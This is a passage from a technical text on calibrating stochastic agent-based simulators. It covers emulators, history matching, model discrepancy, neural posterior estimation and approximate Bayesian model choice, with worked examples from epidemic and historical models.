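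Emulating quantiles avoids having to sort the runs. A quantile is the level below which a given proportion of runs fall. *Calibrating a Stochastic Agent Based Model Using Quantile-based Emulation* (Fadikar, Higdon and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to a simulated Ebola epidemic in Liberia. The team ran an agent-based model 100 times at each of 100 parameter sets. At some sets, some runs died out before week 20 while others kept growing all year. The team replaced each group of 100 runs with five curves, from the 5 per cent to the 95 per cent quantile, and gave the emulator the quantile level as a sixth input alongside the five parameters. The calibration then estimated the quantile level too, so a large outbreak could be attributed to high transmissibility or to chance. With 20 weeks of data, the predicted peak was most likely between weeks 20 and 30 but could have been as late as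 week 48.

Quantile emulation needs many replicates. With only 20 at each population size in the fish example, the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles were erratic. The emulator can also predict quantiles in the wrong order, such as a 27.5 per cent quantile above the median. In the collapse example, the median jumps from 1 to 5 per cent when the probability of collapse passes one half, and a smooth Gaussian process would turn that jump into a gradual change.

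### Random forests

Random forests handle jumps more easily. A decision tree repeatedly splits the parameter space into boxes and predicts one value in each box. A random forest averages many such trees. Robertson, Safta and colleagues used one to emulate CityCOVID, which simulates 2.7 million people in Chicago, in *Bayesian Calibration of Stochastic Agent Based Model via Random Forest* (2024). They summarised the curves of hospitalisations and deaths with four numbers and trained 500 trees to predict those numbers from four parameters. The typical error on curves not used in training was below 5 per cent.

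Robertson and colleagues report results similar to those of an earlier calibration in a fraction of the computing time, but this excludes the time needed to train the forest. Training used 35,000 runs (50 for each of 700 parameter sets), whereas the earlier calibration needed just over 32,000. They also relied on that calibration to choose the parameters and their ranges. The forest would save computing time mainly if someone reused it, for example with new data.

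They averaged the 50 runs at each parameter set before training, so the forest has no information about how much runs vary. Their likelihood also has no separate term for the forest's error. Their posterior is narrower than the earlier one for three of the four parameters, but some of that precision may be spurious. When they ran CityCOVID itself at 100 draws from the posterior, it matched deaths better than the earlier calibration did, but hospitalisations worse.

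### Checking the emulator and fitting it again

A good emulator makes errors about as large as it predicts. To check this, the modeller compares its predictions with simulator runs that were not used to fit it, dividing each prediction error by the emulator's standard deviation. Values above 3 suggest that the emulator understates its uncertainty. If nearly all the values are far below 1, it overstates its uncertainty, which wastes runs. With a random simulator, the calculation must also allow for noise in the new runs.

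Leave-one-out checks need no additional runs. The modeller removes one parameter set with all its replicates, predicts its output from the others, and repeats this for every set. But these checks test the emulator only at parameter values where the simulator has already been run. In the two-run example, predicting either run from the other gives an error of less than one standard deviation, so the emulator passes. A held-out run at w₀ = 0.9 would reveal the error of 3.3 standard deviations.

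That error is harmless for history matching. The emulator gives w₀ = 0.9 an implausibility of 0.6, while the true figure is 9.2, so the modeller keeps a bad value that a later wave can discard. The hmer package makes this comparison for every checking run and highlights the dangerous errors, where the emulator rules out a value at which the simulator would match the data.

Each wave needs a new emulator. The mogp-emulator documentation recommends fitting it only to the surviving region, using the new runs and any earlier ones that still lie inside that region. In the HPV study, if an emulator failed its checks, the team widened the emulator's uncertainty, changed its trend or added runs. If that didn't work, they excluded the output until the next wave. After 16 waves and 180,000 runs, the emulators' variance averaged 4 per cent of the other variances, so better emulators would have changed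 little.

The team then fitted another emulator to forecasts of annual cancer cases. In 500 runs from the surviving region, the change in annual cases between 2020 and 2030 ranged from −5.7 to +4.5 per cent. The emulator's predictions for 5,000 surviving parameter sets ranged more widely, from −7.5 to +5.8 per cent. Running the simulator at the sets with the most extreme predictions would show whether the wider range is real.

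### The Covasim calibration

O'Gara and colleagues combined hetGP, history matching and approximate Bayesian computation to recalibrate Covasim, the model of COVID-19 in Seattle. The original calibration had used more than 100,000 runs, or nearly 35 days of computing. They varied the same four parameters:

- the chance of transmission per contact per day;
- the change in transmission at work and in the community after 23 March 2020;
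- the change in transmission in long-term care homes after that date;
- how much more likely people with symptoms are to take a test.

They ran 50 parameter sets in each wave, with 25 runs per set in the first wave and 20 in later waves. Earlier trials with more parameter sets and fewer replicates had given less reliable variance estimates. They then used the emulators to predict the output at every point of a grid with 40 values per parameter, or 2,560,000 points. This took minutes, whereas running Covasim once at each point would have taken almost two and a half years at about 30 seconds per run.

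| Wave | Outputs compared with data | Cutoff | Surviving points | Share of the original volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.0 | 184,974 | 7.23% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.0 | 142,813 | 5.58% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.7 | 54,848 | 2.14% |
| 4 | 11 | 2.5 | 21,114 | 0.82% |

The outputs were diagnoses, deaths and active infections on various dates. Wave 3 used the same outputs as wave 2, so its reduction came from better emulators and a stricter cutoff. A stricter cutoff is also more likely to discard the best parameter set. If the 11 errors in wave 4 were independent and normal, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time with a cutoff of 3 and about 13 per cent of the time with a cutoff of 2.5. The actual risks are smaller because many of the outputs are cumulative counts and therefore strongly correlated.

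The surviving points formed a ridge, with higher transmission rates matched by larger falls in transmission at work and in the community. To assign probabilities within this region, the team fitted new emulators to the daily series of diagnoses and deaths and drew 10,000 posterior samples by approximate Bayesian computation. They ran this step on the emulators instead of Covasim, so any emulator error carries over into the posterior. Their priors were bell curves based on the mean and spread of the surviving points. This partly counts the same data twice, because diagnoses and deaths had already determined which points survived. A flat prior over the surviving region would largely have avoided this.

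They then ran Covasim at 50 of the posterior samples with new random numbers. The results matched diagnoses and deaths well and active infections less well. When they continued the simulations past the end of the stay-at-home order, infections spiked, and the original calibration appeared to follow the data more closely.

This calibration took 5,300 runs, about a twentieth as many as the original calibration, but the two had different goals. The original collected individual runs that fitted the data, each combining parameter values with a particular sequence of random numbers. O'Gara and colleagues looked for parameter values that fit on average across random number sequences, which is more useful for applying the model to another city.

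The figure of 0.82 per cent also depends on the assumption that discrepancy and measurement error are zero. The implausibility then includes only the variance the emulator predicts for Covasim's output, so the calibration attributes any mismatch beyond that to wrong parameter values and none to errors in Covasim or the case counts. Adding a discrepancy variance equal to the predicted variance would have divided every implausibility by √2, and points scoring up to 3.5 would have passed the final cutoff. Anyone less confident in Covasim would have reason to keep a larger region.

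### Emulators from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods try to represent more than a mean and a variance, or to combine different kinds of emulator. *MF-GLaM* (2025) predicts the entire distribution of a random simulator's output using generalized lambda distributions, a flexible family of curves. These can be skewed but cannot have two separate peaks, so a simulator that tips would still need separate treatment. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which models crime policy in Bolivia, combines a Gaussian process with tree-based emulators. Its stated uncertainty includes the disagreement between them, which gives a useful warning where they extrapolate differently, but not where they make the same error.

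*Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) instead uses emulators inside two search algorithms for finding the best fit, and tests them on a model of asset prices and one of economic growth. This can save simulator runs, but a single best fit does not show how far a ridge of similarly good fits extends. *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (2026) trains one neural network to generate artificial summary statistics for given parameter values and another to estimate the posterior from summaries. The artificial summaries enlarge the training set without further simulator runs, but they also reproduce the first network's mistakes.

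*Learning Individual Behavior in Agent-Based Models with Graph Diffusion Networks* (2025) describes an emulator of individual agents. It is a neural network trained on who interacts with whom and how each agent's state changes, and it learns the probabilities of each agent's next state without access to the model's rules. The study tested it on a predator-prey model and on Schelling's model of segregation, in which unhappy households move. For Schelling's model, the network had to infer the households' behaviour from data that did not show which of them were unhappy. Such an emulator could in principle reproduce tipping, because the aggregate outcome would arise from the agents' interactions, as it does in the original model. But small errors in the individual probabilities could accumulate over a long simulation, so a modeller would have to check how often the emulator's runs tip as well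 as how well it predicts each agent's next step.

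## Ruling out compared with estimating a full posterior

With a good emulator, a modeller can use the same simulator runs to calculate either the region of parameter space that is not ruled out or a posterior. The points in the region are unweighted and the region may be empty, whereas the probabilities in a posterior always add up to one.

The difference is clearest when the data conflict. In the earlier example with two contradictory low-wage episodes, the elite share rose by 0.010 in one and fell by 0.010 in the other, and history matching ruled out every pair of parameter values. An analyst could instead calculate a posterior, assuming normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.002 and a flat prior over the predicted changes. The posterior for the predicted low-wage change would be centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0014, so both observations would lie about seven posterior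 standard deviations from the centre. The posterior would be just as narrow if the elite share had stayed constant in both episodes, because with normal errors of fixed size its width does not depend on whether the observations agree.

A careful Bayesian would notice the conflict, because the squared implausibilities at the best parameter values add up to 50, when chance would give about 1. Van Dyk (2010), in *Comment on Article by Vernon et al*, describes this as ordinary model checking, in which a maximised likelihood much lower than expected means the model is inadequate. But this check is separate from computing the posterior, and an analyst who skips it still gets a posterior that looks reasonable.

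### How the error model determines the weights

The table compares three pairs from the original elite-share example, assuming equal prior weights and normal errors. The last two columns show each pair's posterior weight relative to the best pair's.

| m | w₀ | Forecast at w = 0.5 | Standard deviation 0.002 | Standard deviation 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00144 | 1.077 | +0.033 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 1.0 | +0.040 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
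| 0.0005 | 1.6 | +0.022 | 0.003 | 0.24 |

If these were the only candidates, the third pair would have a probability of 0.3 per cent with the smaller errors and 13 per cent with the larger ones. Only this pair forecasts a rise of less than three percentage points, so the larger errors make such a rise about forty times as probable, although the historical record is the same. The precision of the posterior comes from the error model, whose largest term is often a guess about discrepancy.

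### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that analysts should estimate the discrepancy along with the parameters. Their model is

z = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where z is an observation, f the simulator, θ its parameters and ε the measurement noise. x stands for the known conditions of the observation, such as the relative wage in an episode. The discrepancy δ(x) is an unknown function of those conditions, and Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior centred on zero. History matching usually starts from the same equation, as Salter and Williamson (2021), in *Efficient calibration for high-dimensional computer model output using basis methods*, point out, but it needs only a mean and a variance for each error term.

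The parameters and the discrepancy are confounded, because for any value of θ some δ(x) accounts for the whole difference between the simulator and reality. In the elite-share example, the pair m = 0.0005 and w₀ = 1.6 fits both episodes perfectly if the discrepancy is zero when wages are low and −0.0068 when they are high, perhaps because a war killed part of the elite. The pair m = 0.00144 and w₀ = 1.077 fits them with almost no discrepancy. Only a prior belief about how large discrepancies tend to be can favour one explanation over the other. Even unlimited observations would not help, because they would determine only the sum of f and δ.

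### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied the problem with a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator computes this work as βx. The true β is 0.65, but friction reduces the real work to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). At x = 4, this is a sixth less than the simulator predicts with the true β.

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows that if the analyst ignores the discrepancy between model and reality, more data can make them more certain of a wrong answer. With 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of β is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which is three standard deviations from the true value. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, which is nearly seven standard deviations away. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts observed.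 Unlimited data would give 0.605 for efforts up to 2, 0.565 for efforts up to 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. A coupling strength fitted to episodes of mild labour displacement could be wrong for severe displacement in the same way.

Adding a Gaussian process discrepancy makes the posterior much wider, and more data no longer make it worse, but it still misses 0.65. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, list the original study's average estimates as 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. The model predicts well within the range of the data. Its predictions improve with more observations at x = 1.5, but not at x = 6, which is beyond the data. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise consider the approach unstable for estimating parameters and more robust for prediction.

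Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan got close to the true value only when they added knowledge about friction. They required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638. Li and Xiong object that such conditions on slopes are hard to obtain. Their method needs only a range of inputs over which the discrepancy averages zero. It gives 0.629 when that range is efforts up to 1, where friction matters little, and 0.574 when it is the whole range, the default. Both remedies work because the modeller knows where the simulator is most trustworthy.

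*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends another remedy, calibrating against several outputs or operating conditions. This makes it easier to tell a parameter's effect from model discrepancy, for much the same reason that a second pattern helps to distinguish parameter combinations that fit the first equally well. But it works only if the discrepancy cannot vary freely from one output to the next.

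History matching also has this problem. Suppose the only observations are the machine's true outputs at x = 1 and x = 4, which are 0.619 and 2.167, with a measurement error of 0.01. The table shows the results of both methods, using a cutoff of 3 for history matching, and a flat prior and independent normal errors for the posterior. The discrepancy's standard deviation is given as a percentage of the observed output.

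| Discrepancy | Values of β not ruled out | Posterior mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.546 (0.002) |
| 5% | 0.521 to 0.623 | 0.574 (0.021) |
| 10% | 0.431 to 0.704 | 0.575 (0.041) |

With no allowance for discrepancy, the empty region shows that the simulator is wrong, while the posterior is extremely precise but more than 40 standard deviations from the true value. With a 10 per cent allowance, both methods keep 0.65 among the reasonable values. History matching can mislead in the middle row, where the region is no longer empty but excludes the true value. A region with values in it therefore does not prove that the allowance for discrepancy is large enough.

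Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, say that confounding is not an issue in their approach because they assess the discrepancy separately instead of estimating it from the calibration data. This removes the statistical problem, but the answer then depends on the separate assessment, as the three rows show.

### The case for specifying less

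In *Rejoinder*, Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2010) defend history matching against van Dyk and other critics of their galaxy study. They argue mainly that analysts should not specify more than they believe. An expert may be able to give a standard deviation for the discrepancy, but a full Bayesian analysis needs a joint distribution for all the uncertain quantities. Analysts often choose that distribution for mathematical convenience, and it can strongly affect the posterior.

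For the pair m = 0.004 and w₀ = 0.9, the likelihood relative to the best pair is below 10⁻¹⁸ if the errors are normal, but about 10⁻⁴ if they follow a heavier-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's t with four degrees of freedom). Few historians could say which distribution describes the errors in their records. The implausibility is 9.2 under either distribution, because it uses only the errors' standard deviation.

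Vernon and colleagues also deny that their simulator, Galform, has a single true parameter value. Many of its parameters exist only inside the model, and some may disappear from later versions. It is therefore unclear what the probability that a value is the true one would mean, but we know what it means for a value to reproduce the observed galaxies. The same applies to a coupling strength, which summarises many laws, habits and institutions in one number.

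There is some evidence that a posterior can be too narrow. Two critics, Lawrence and Higdon, carried out a Bayesian calibration using 1,414 runs from the second wave of the galaxy study. Several runs that the astronomers later found acceptable lay outside the posterior's high-probability region. This is suggestive, but the two analyses treated model discrepancy differently. Lawrence and Higdon fixed three of its settings, while Vernon and colleagues discarded a parameter value only if it failed at every setting the expert allowed. A high-probability region is also supposed to leave out some acceptable but less probable values.

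### The case for probabilities

Van Dyk replies that history matching in effect uses a likelihood. If the errors are independent and normal with fixed variances, the log-likelihood is −½ times the sum of the squared implausibilities, plus a constant. For a single target, an implausibility cutoff of 3 therefore keeps every parameter value whose likelihood is at least e^(−4.5), or 1.1 per cent, of the maximum, and treats them all alike. Van Dyk would instead weight these values by their posterior density, and he suspects that a full normal specification would only slightly change the galaxy results.

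Vernon and colleagues answer that an emulator's variance changes with the parameters, which adds a term to the log-likelihood that implausibility lacks. This difference shrinks as the emulator improves, so by the last wave, implausibility and the log-likelihood should rank parameter values in nearly the same order if the errors are close to normal.

The stronger argument for a posterior is that decisions often need probabilities. Suppose a reform costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10 units if the elite share rises by more than three percentage points. The reform is worthwhile if the probability of such a rise is above 10 per cent. Forecasts in the surviving region range from 0.007 to 0.059, but this range doesn't give that probability. Goldstein, in *Bayes linear strategies for emulation and history matching for complex computer models*, suggests evaluating possible actions across the whole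 region to find the safest ones. That is enough if one action does well everywhere, but here neither adopting nor rejecting the reform does.

People also tend to read probabilities into the surviving region, which has none. If an analyst samples m evenly between the ends of its surviving range, 0.00008 and 0.0028, about 66 per cent of the sample lies above 0.001. Sampling log m evenly over the same range gives 29 per cent. Treating counts of surviving points as probabilities therefore uses a prior without defending it, whereas stating the prior would at least let others object to it.

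Van Dyk also complains that an expert's judgement about discrepancy can decide whether the simulator passes. Vernon and colleagues accept that the judgement matters, and say that theirs came from monthly meetings with the expert over more than two years. They also think that any Bayesian analysis needs such judgements to deal with discrepancy. They are right, so van Dyk's complaint applies to a posterior at least as much as to a region.

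### Neural posterior estimation when the simulator is wrong

Much recent work estimates the posterior directly with a neural network. In neural posterior estimation, the analyst has to:

1. draw many parameter values from the prior and simulate data for each;
2. train a network that takes simulated summaries s and returns a probability distribution q(θ | s), adjusting it to give high density to the parameter values that produced them;
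3. enter the observed summaries and read off the posterior.

In symbols, step 2 minimises the average of −log q(θ | s) over the simulated pairs. The network is often a normalising flow, which turns a simple bell curve into a more complicated shape through a series of reversible transformations. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method often needs far fewer runs than approximate Bayesian computation because it uses every simulation instead of rejecting those that don't match. An analyst can also reuse the trained network for new data.

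But the network learns only from data that the simulator can produce. In the example with contradictory episodes, the simulator always predicts the same change for both low-wage episodes. If the analyst adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each, the difference between the two simulated changes has a standard deviation of 0.0028. The observed difference is 0.020, about seven times as large. The training data would almost never include such a pair, so the network would have to extrapolate. Kelly and colleagues report that these extrapolations are often overconfident or misleading.

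Some methods fail more predictably than neural posterior estimation. Approximate Bayesian computation concentrates on the parameter values whose summaries come closest to the data. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), ordinary sampling with a known likelihood also settles on a wrong but interpretable value, the one that brings the model's distribution closest to the real one. Neural posterior estimation is not guaranteed to settle on such a value. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that even a moderate mismatch between model and data can make the posterior less accurate and less well calibrated.

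One remedy is to add an error model. In robust neural posterior estimation, each summary has either a small normal error or, with some probability, one that can be very large. The method infers which summaries the simulator cannot reproduce and corrects the observed summaries before passing them to the network. Kelly and colleagues trace this idea to Kennedy and O'Hagan. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) learns the error model from data and reports better-calibrated posteriors on several test problems with wrong simulators.

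Another remedy is to compare simulations with the data again. Kelly and colleagues first run a rough approximate Bayesian computation to discard simulations far from the observations, then train a robust network on the rest. This improved accuracy, calibration and predictive fit over standard methods in two artificial examples and a real one. The first step also removes simulations with undefined outputs, which 99.98 per cent of draws from the prior produced in one detailed model of a brain cell. Li and Tang's second stage runs further simulations close to the data. In a test on real radio measurements with a simulator known to be wrong, it markedly improved the predictions, which also fitted better than those of a method designed for wrong simulators.

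These results are encouraging for prediction, but a better fit to data of the same kind is weak evidence that the parameters are right. The Kennedy–O'Hagan model also predicted the simple machine well within the range of its data, even though its estimate of β was wrong.

### When to add weights

If the discrepancy is poorly known, the modeller should first rule out values using a generous discrepancy, then weight the remaining values only if the error model can be defended. Both schools could accept this order. Vernon and colleagues recommend a history match before any Bayesian calibration of a complex simulator, and van Dyk proposes the second step, weighting the values that remain.

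Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a predator-prey model with three parameters, using artificial data from a more complex version. They began with a discrepancy of 15 per cent of the output, which ruled out all but 60 of 750 runs. They then estimated part of the discrepancy by changing quantities that the simulator normally holds fixed. In 200 variations of one surviving run, they altered the starting populations and let the birth, predation and death rates drift over time. The estimated discrepancy varied over time, and its errors were strongly correlated between dates and species. Even with a further 2 per cent for everything these experiments could not test, the total was well below 15 per cent. A modeller can use this better estimate to rule out more parameter values and then, if the parameters have a clear physical meaning, calculate a posterior within the remaining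 region.

The 2 per cent is a nominal figure, and in a model of a society the corresponding part would probably be the largest. Experiments on a simulator cannot measure the effect of an institution the simulator leaves out. To defend an error model there, the modeller needs a reason for the size of the discrepancy that is independent of the fit, such as the simulator's errors on episodes kept out of the calibration. The modeller should also recalculate the posterior with the discrepancy halved and doubled, and with heavier-tailed errors. If the decision changes, as it could when a probability moves from 0.3 to 13 per cent, the modeller should report the surviving region and its range of forecasts without weights.

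## Comparing rival model structures

Any posterior for m and w₀ depends on the assumed form of the elite-share rule. Under that rule the share changes each year by m(w₀ − w)/w, but a historian could just as well propose k(w₀ − w). With k = 0.00156 and w₀ = 1.12, this rival also fits both episodes almost exactly. Yet if the relative wage falls to 0.5, the rival forecasts a rise of 0.019 in the elite share, while the original rule with its best-fitting m and w₀ forecasts a rise of 0.033. The usual Bayesian tool for comparing such structures is the Bayes factor.

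### Bayes factors

The Bayes factor for model 1 against model 2 is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the observed data y:

B₁₂ = p(y | M₁) / p(y | M₂), where p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

The integral, called the marginal likelihood, averages the likelihood over the prior for that model's parameters. Multiplying the prior odds of the two models by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. If the prior odds are even, a Bayes factor of 4 gives model 1 a posterior probability of 80 per cent.

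Averaging penalises flexible models, because a model that can produce a very wide range of outcomes gives a low probability to the observed one. Averaging also makes the answer depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the question is whether wages affect the elite share at all, so the rival model fixes m at zero. Assume normal errors, a uniform prior for w₀ from 0.5 to 1.5, and a uniform prior for m from zero to some upper limit. The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of a coupling.

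| Upper limit for m | Standard deviation 0.002 | Standard deviation 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.16 |

Raising the prior's upper limit on m from 0.01 to 0.1 would hardly change the posterior, since the data exclude all the added values. But those values would hold nine tenths of the prior, so the Bayes factor would fall to a tenth of its previous value. With the larger errors, the same two episodes would then favour no coupling, whereas before they slightly favoured one. Anyone who reports a Bayes factor should therefore report how it changes under other reasonable priors.

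### Counting accepted runs

Approximate Bayesian computation can estimate a Bayes factor without a likelihood by treating the choice of model as one more unknown:

1. pick a model at random according to the prior probabilities of the models;
2. draw that model's parameters from their prior, and run it;
3. record which model it was if the simulated summaries fall within the tolerance;
4. repeat many times, and divide the number of accepted runs from model 1 by the number from model 2.

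If the models had equal prior probabilities, this ratio is the estimated Bayes factor. Otherwise the analyst divides it by the prior odds. All the models must share the same summaries, distance and tolerance.

Geneticists use the method widely. For example, *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece* compares four population histories, with 160,000 runs of each, and calculates each history's share of the closest 0.25, 1 and 2.5 per cent of all runs. *Tableware trade in the Roman East* is closer to the historical problems considered here. It uses approximate Bayesian computation to compare rival hypotheses in an agent-based model of ancient trade.

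### Two data sets with the same sum

*Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (Robert, Cornuet and colleagues, 2011) describes a flaw in the counting method. A summary can be sufficient for each model's parameters and still omit the information needed to choose between the models.

Their simplest example compares two models of counts, such as the numbers of revolts in three decades. Under a Poisson model, every decade has the same underlying rate λ. Under a geometric model, a decade has y revolts with probability p^y(1 − p), which is what results if the rate varies randomly between decades, following an exponential distribution. In both models, the total number of revolts is sufficient for the unknown parameter.

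The data sets (2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 6) both sum to 6. Under the Poisson model, each of the six revolts is equally likely to fall in any decade, so there are 3⁶ = 729 equally likely ways to place them. Of these, 6!/(2! 2! 2!) = 90 give (2, 2, 2) and one gives (0, 0, 6). Under the geometric model, every data set with this sum has the same probability, p⁶(1 − p)³. There are 28 such data sets, so each has a probability of 1/28 given the sum.

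Neither conditional probability involves λ or p, which is why the sum is enough for estimating them. But the conditional probabilities differ between the models, and the counting method never uses them. In general, if g₁(y) and g₂(y) are the probabilities of the full data given a summary that is sufficient within each model, then

true Bayes factor = g₁(y)/g₂(y) × Bayes factor from the summary

The priors that Robert and colleagues used, exponential with mean 1 for λ and uniform for p, give the last term. Under these priors, about 4.4 per cent of Poisson runs and 3.3 per cent of geometric runs sum to exactly 6, a ratio of 1.33.

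| | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson probability given the sum | 90/729 = 0.123 | 1/729 = 0.0014 |
| Geometric probability given the sum | 1/28 = 0.036 | 1/28 = 0.036 |
| Omitted factor g₁/g₂ | 3.46 | 0.038 |
| Bayes factor from the sum | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| True Bayes factor | 4.61 | 0.051 |

The true Bayes factors differ 90-fold between the two cases. Starting from even odds, the method gives the Poisson model a probability of 57 per cent in both. The correct probabilities are 82 per cent for the evenly spread revolts and 5 per cent for the clustered ones.

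### Why more data or a smaller tolerance may not help

The tolerance in this example is already zero, because only runs with a sum of exactly 6 count. More observations don't help either. As their number grows, the Bayes factor from the sum settles at

(θ₀ + 1)² e^(−θ₀)

where θ₀ is the true average count. (The published formula has an extra 1/θ₀, from an algebra slip that does not affect the conclusion.) For an average of 2, the limit is 1.22, whichever model is true. With 50 Poisson observations averaging 2, the true Bayes factor would typically be around 20,000.

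Robert, Marin and Pillai (2011), in *Why approximate Bayesian computational (ABC) methods cannot handle model choice problems*, report the same behaviour when comparing two time-series models, one in which each value depends on one past random shock and one in which it depends on two. As the tolerance shrank, the estimated Bayes factor for the two-shock model stayed at about 2.3, although the true value was 17.7.

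How much this matters in practice depends on the summaries and the data. In *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, Robert and colleagues simulated genetic data under rival population histories and compared the counting method with a much more computationally intensive approximation of the likelihood. They kept the data sets small to make the choice difficult. With 24 summaries and one unknown parameter, the two methods almost always chose the same history. With 15 summaries, they disagreed on 12 per cent of the data sets, and in a more complex comparison with 24 summaries and up to six parameters, they disagreed on 26 per cent. When the team used ten times as many genetic markers and more individuals, the counting method chose correctly every time. They advised treating its results as exploratory.

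### Summaries that separate the models

One response is to add the missing information to the sum. Didelot and colleagues showed that the sum and the product y₁! y₂! y₃! are together sufficient for choosing between the Poisson and geometric models. The product is 8 for (2, 2, 2) and 720 for (0, 0, 6), which accounts for the 90-fold difference. But this approach works only when the models have short sufficient statistics, which simulators hardly ever do.

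*Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice* (Marin, Pillai and colleagues, 2011) gives a more general condition. Under some technical assumptions, the Bayes factor from a set of summaries converges on the right model if the wrong model cannot reproduce the expected values of those summaries at any parameter value. If both models can reproduce them, the Bayes factor favours the model with the smaller effective number of parameters, whichever model is true. If these numbers are equal, the Bayes factor does not converge on either model.

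The average count fails this condition, because both the Poisson and the geometric model can produce any positive average. The average and variance together satisfy it. With an average of θ, the variance is θ in a Poisson model and θ + θ² in a geometric model, so no parameter values give the two models the same average and the same variance.

Marin and colleagues tested the condition on normal data and data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with the same variance. With the mean, median and variance as summaries, the estimated probability of the normal model stayed around 0.5 to 0.6 even with 1,000 observations. With only the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), the probability approached one for normal data and zero for Laplace data, even though this summary is useless for estimating the centre of the data.

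They also propose a check that needs only simulations. The analyst calibrates both models, simulates new data from each, and tests whether the average summaries differ. If they don't, the summaries are unsuitable for the comparison. In the normal–Laplace example, the test correctly rejected the poor summaries about 95 per cent of the time and always accepted the set that included the median absolute deviation. However, with enough simulations even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the analyst should also compare the size of the difference with the spread between runs. The underlying theorem, like the results on regression adjustment, holds only in the limit of abundant data.

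Prangle is more optimistic than Robert and colleagues and considers model choice with well-chosen summaries about as trustworthy as parameter estimation. He points out that the models' posterior probabilities are always a short sufficient summary for choosing between them. Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly, but a classifier trained on simulated data can approximate them.

### Random forests that estimate their own error

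Pudlo, Marin and colleagues (2014), in *Reliable ABC model choice via random forests*, use a classifier to choose the model directly. They simulate many data sets from all the models and train a random forest to use each data set's summaries to predict which model produced it. Each tree then classifies the real data, and the model with the most votes is selected. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the simulations, so the error rate can be estimated without further runs by testing trees on simulations left out of their training.

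That rate is an average over all the simulated data sets, and the real data may be easier or harder to classify than most. A second forest therefore estimates the probability of a mistake from the summaries. One minus its estimate at the observed summaries gives an estimate of the chosen model's posterior probability. The share of trees that vote for a model is not its posterior probability. *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (Marin, Pudlo and colleagues, 2015) compares several human population histories. In that comparison, 473 of 500 trees voted for the history in which African Americans have both African and European ancestors, and the second forest gave an estimated posterior probability above 0.999 for that history.

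The same work tests how useless summaries affect the performance of forests, using three simple models for which the best possible error rate is about 25 per cent. The table compares a forest with the counting method, which here keeps a fixed number of the closest runs.

| Pure noise variables added to 3 good summaries | Random forest error | Counting method error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.6% | 27.7% |
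| 4 | 28.8% | 46.8% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 52.6% |
| 100 | 39.1% | 55.9% |

Forests therefore let an analyst include many candidate summaries, which makes it less likely that an important one is missing. Their choices of model are more reliable than their estimates of the posterior probabilities, which were poor in this example even with no noise added. The error rates also assume that one of the candidate models generated the data. If none of them did, the forest still picks one, and a low error rate on simulated data doesn't show that the chosen model is a good one.

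### Distances on the full data

Another remedy is to compare the whole distributions of the simulated and real data instead of summaries, as Bernton, Jacob and colleagues (2019) do in *Approximate Bayesian computation with the Wasserstein distance*. When each observation is a single number, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between matching positions after both data sets are sorted. For (2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 6), the gaps are 2, 2 and 4, so the distance is 2.67, although their sums are equal.

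*Approximate Bayesian Computation with Statistical Distances for Model Selection* (2024) reports that using statistical distances between full datasets gives results close to those from sufficient statistics when such statistics exist, and often strongly supports the correct model when they don't. The approach still has difficulty when each observation has many dimensions. For parameter estimation, *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (2021) describes a comparison in which the best summary statistics always did at least as well as the best full-data distance.

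Sorting also discards the order of events. It makes three decades with 0, 0 and 6 revolts identical to three with 6, 0 and 0, although the first society is becoming less stable and the second more stable. In *A Comparison of Likelihood-Free Methods With and Without Summary Statistics*, Drovandi and Frazier (2021) suggest adding summaries that capture change over time if the basic distance misses it. A model of gradual decline would need these summaries.

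### Checking each model by itself

A Bayes factor is relative, so it can strongly favour the better of two bad models. Predictive checks test whether each model can reproduce the data at all. Ratmann (2011), in *Monte Carlo algorithms for model assessment via conflicting summaries*, looks for summaries that a model cannot match simultaneously, and recommends this as an exploratory alternative to approximate Bayes factors.

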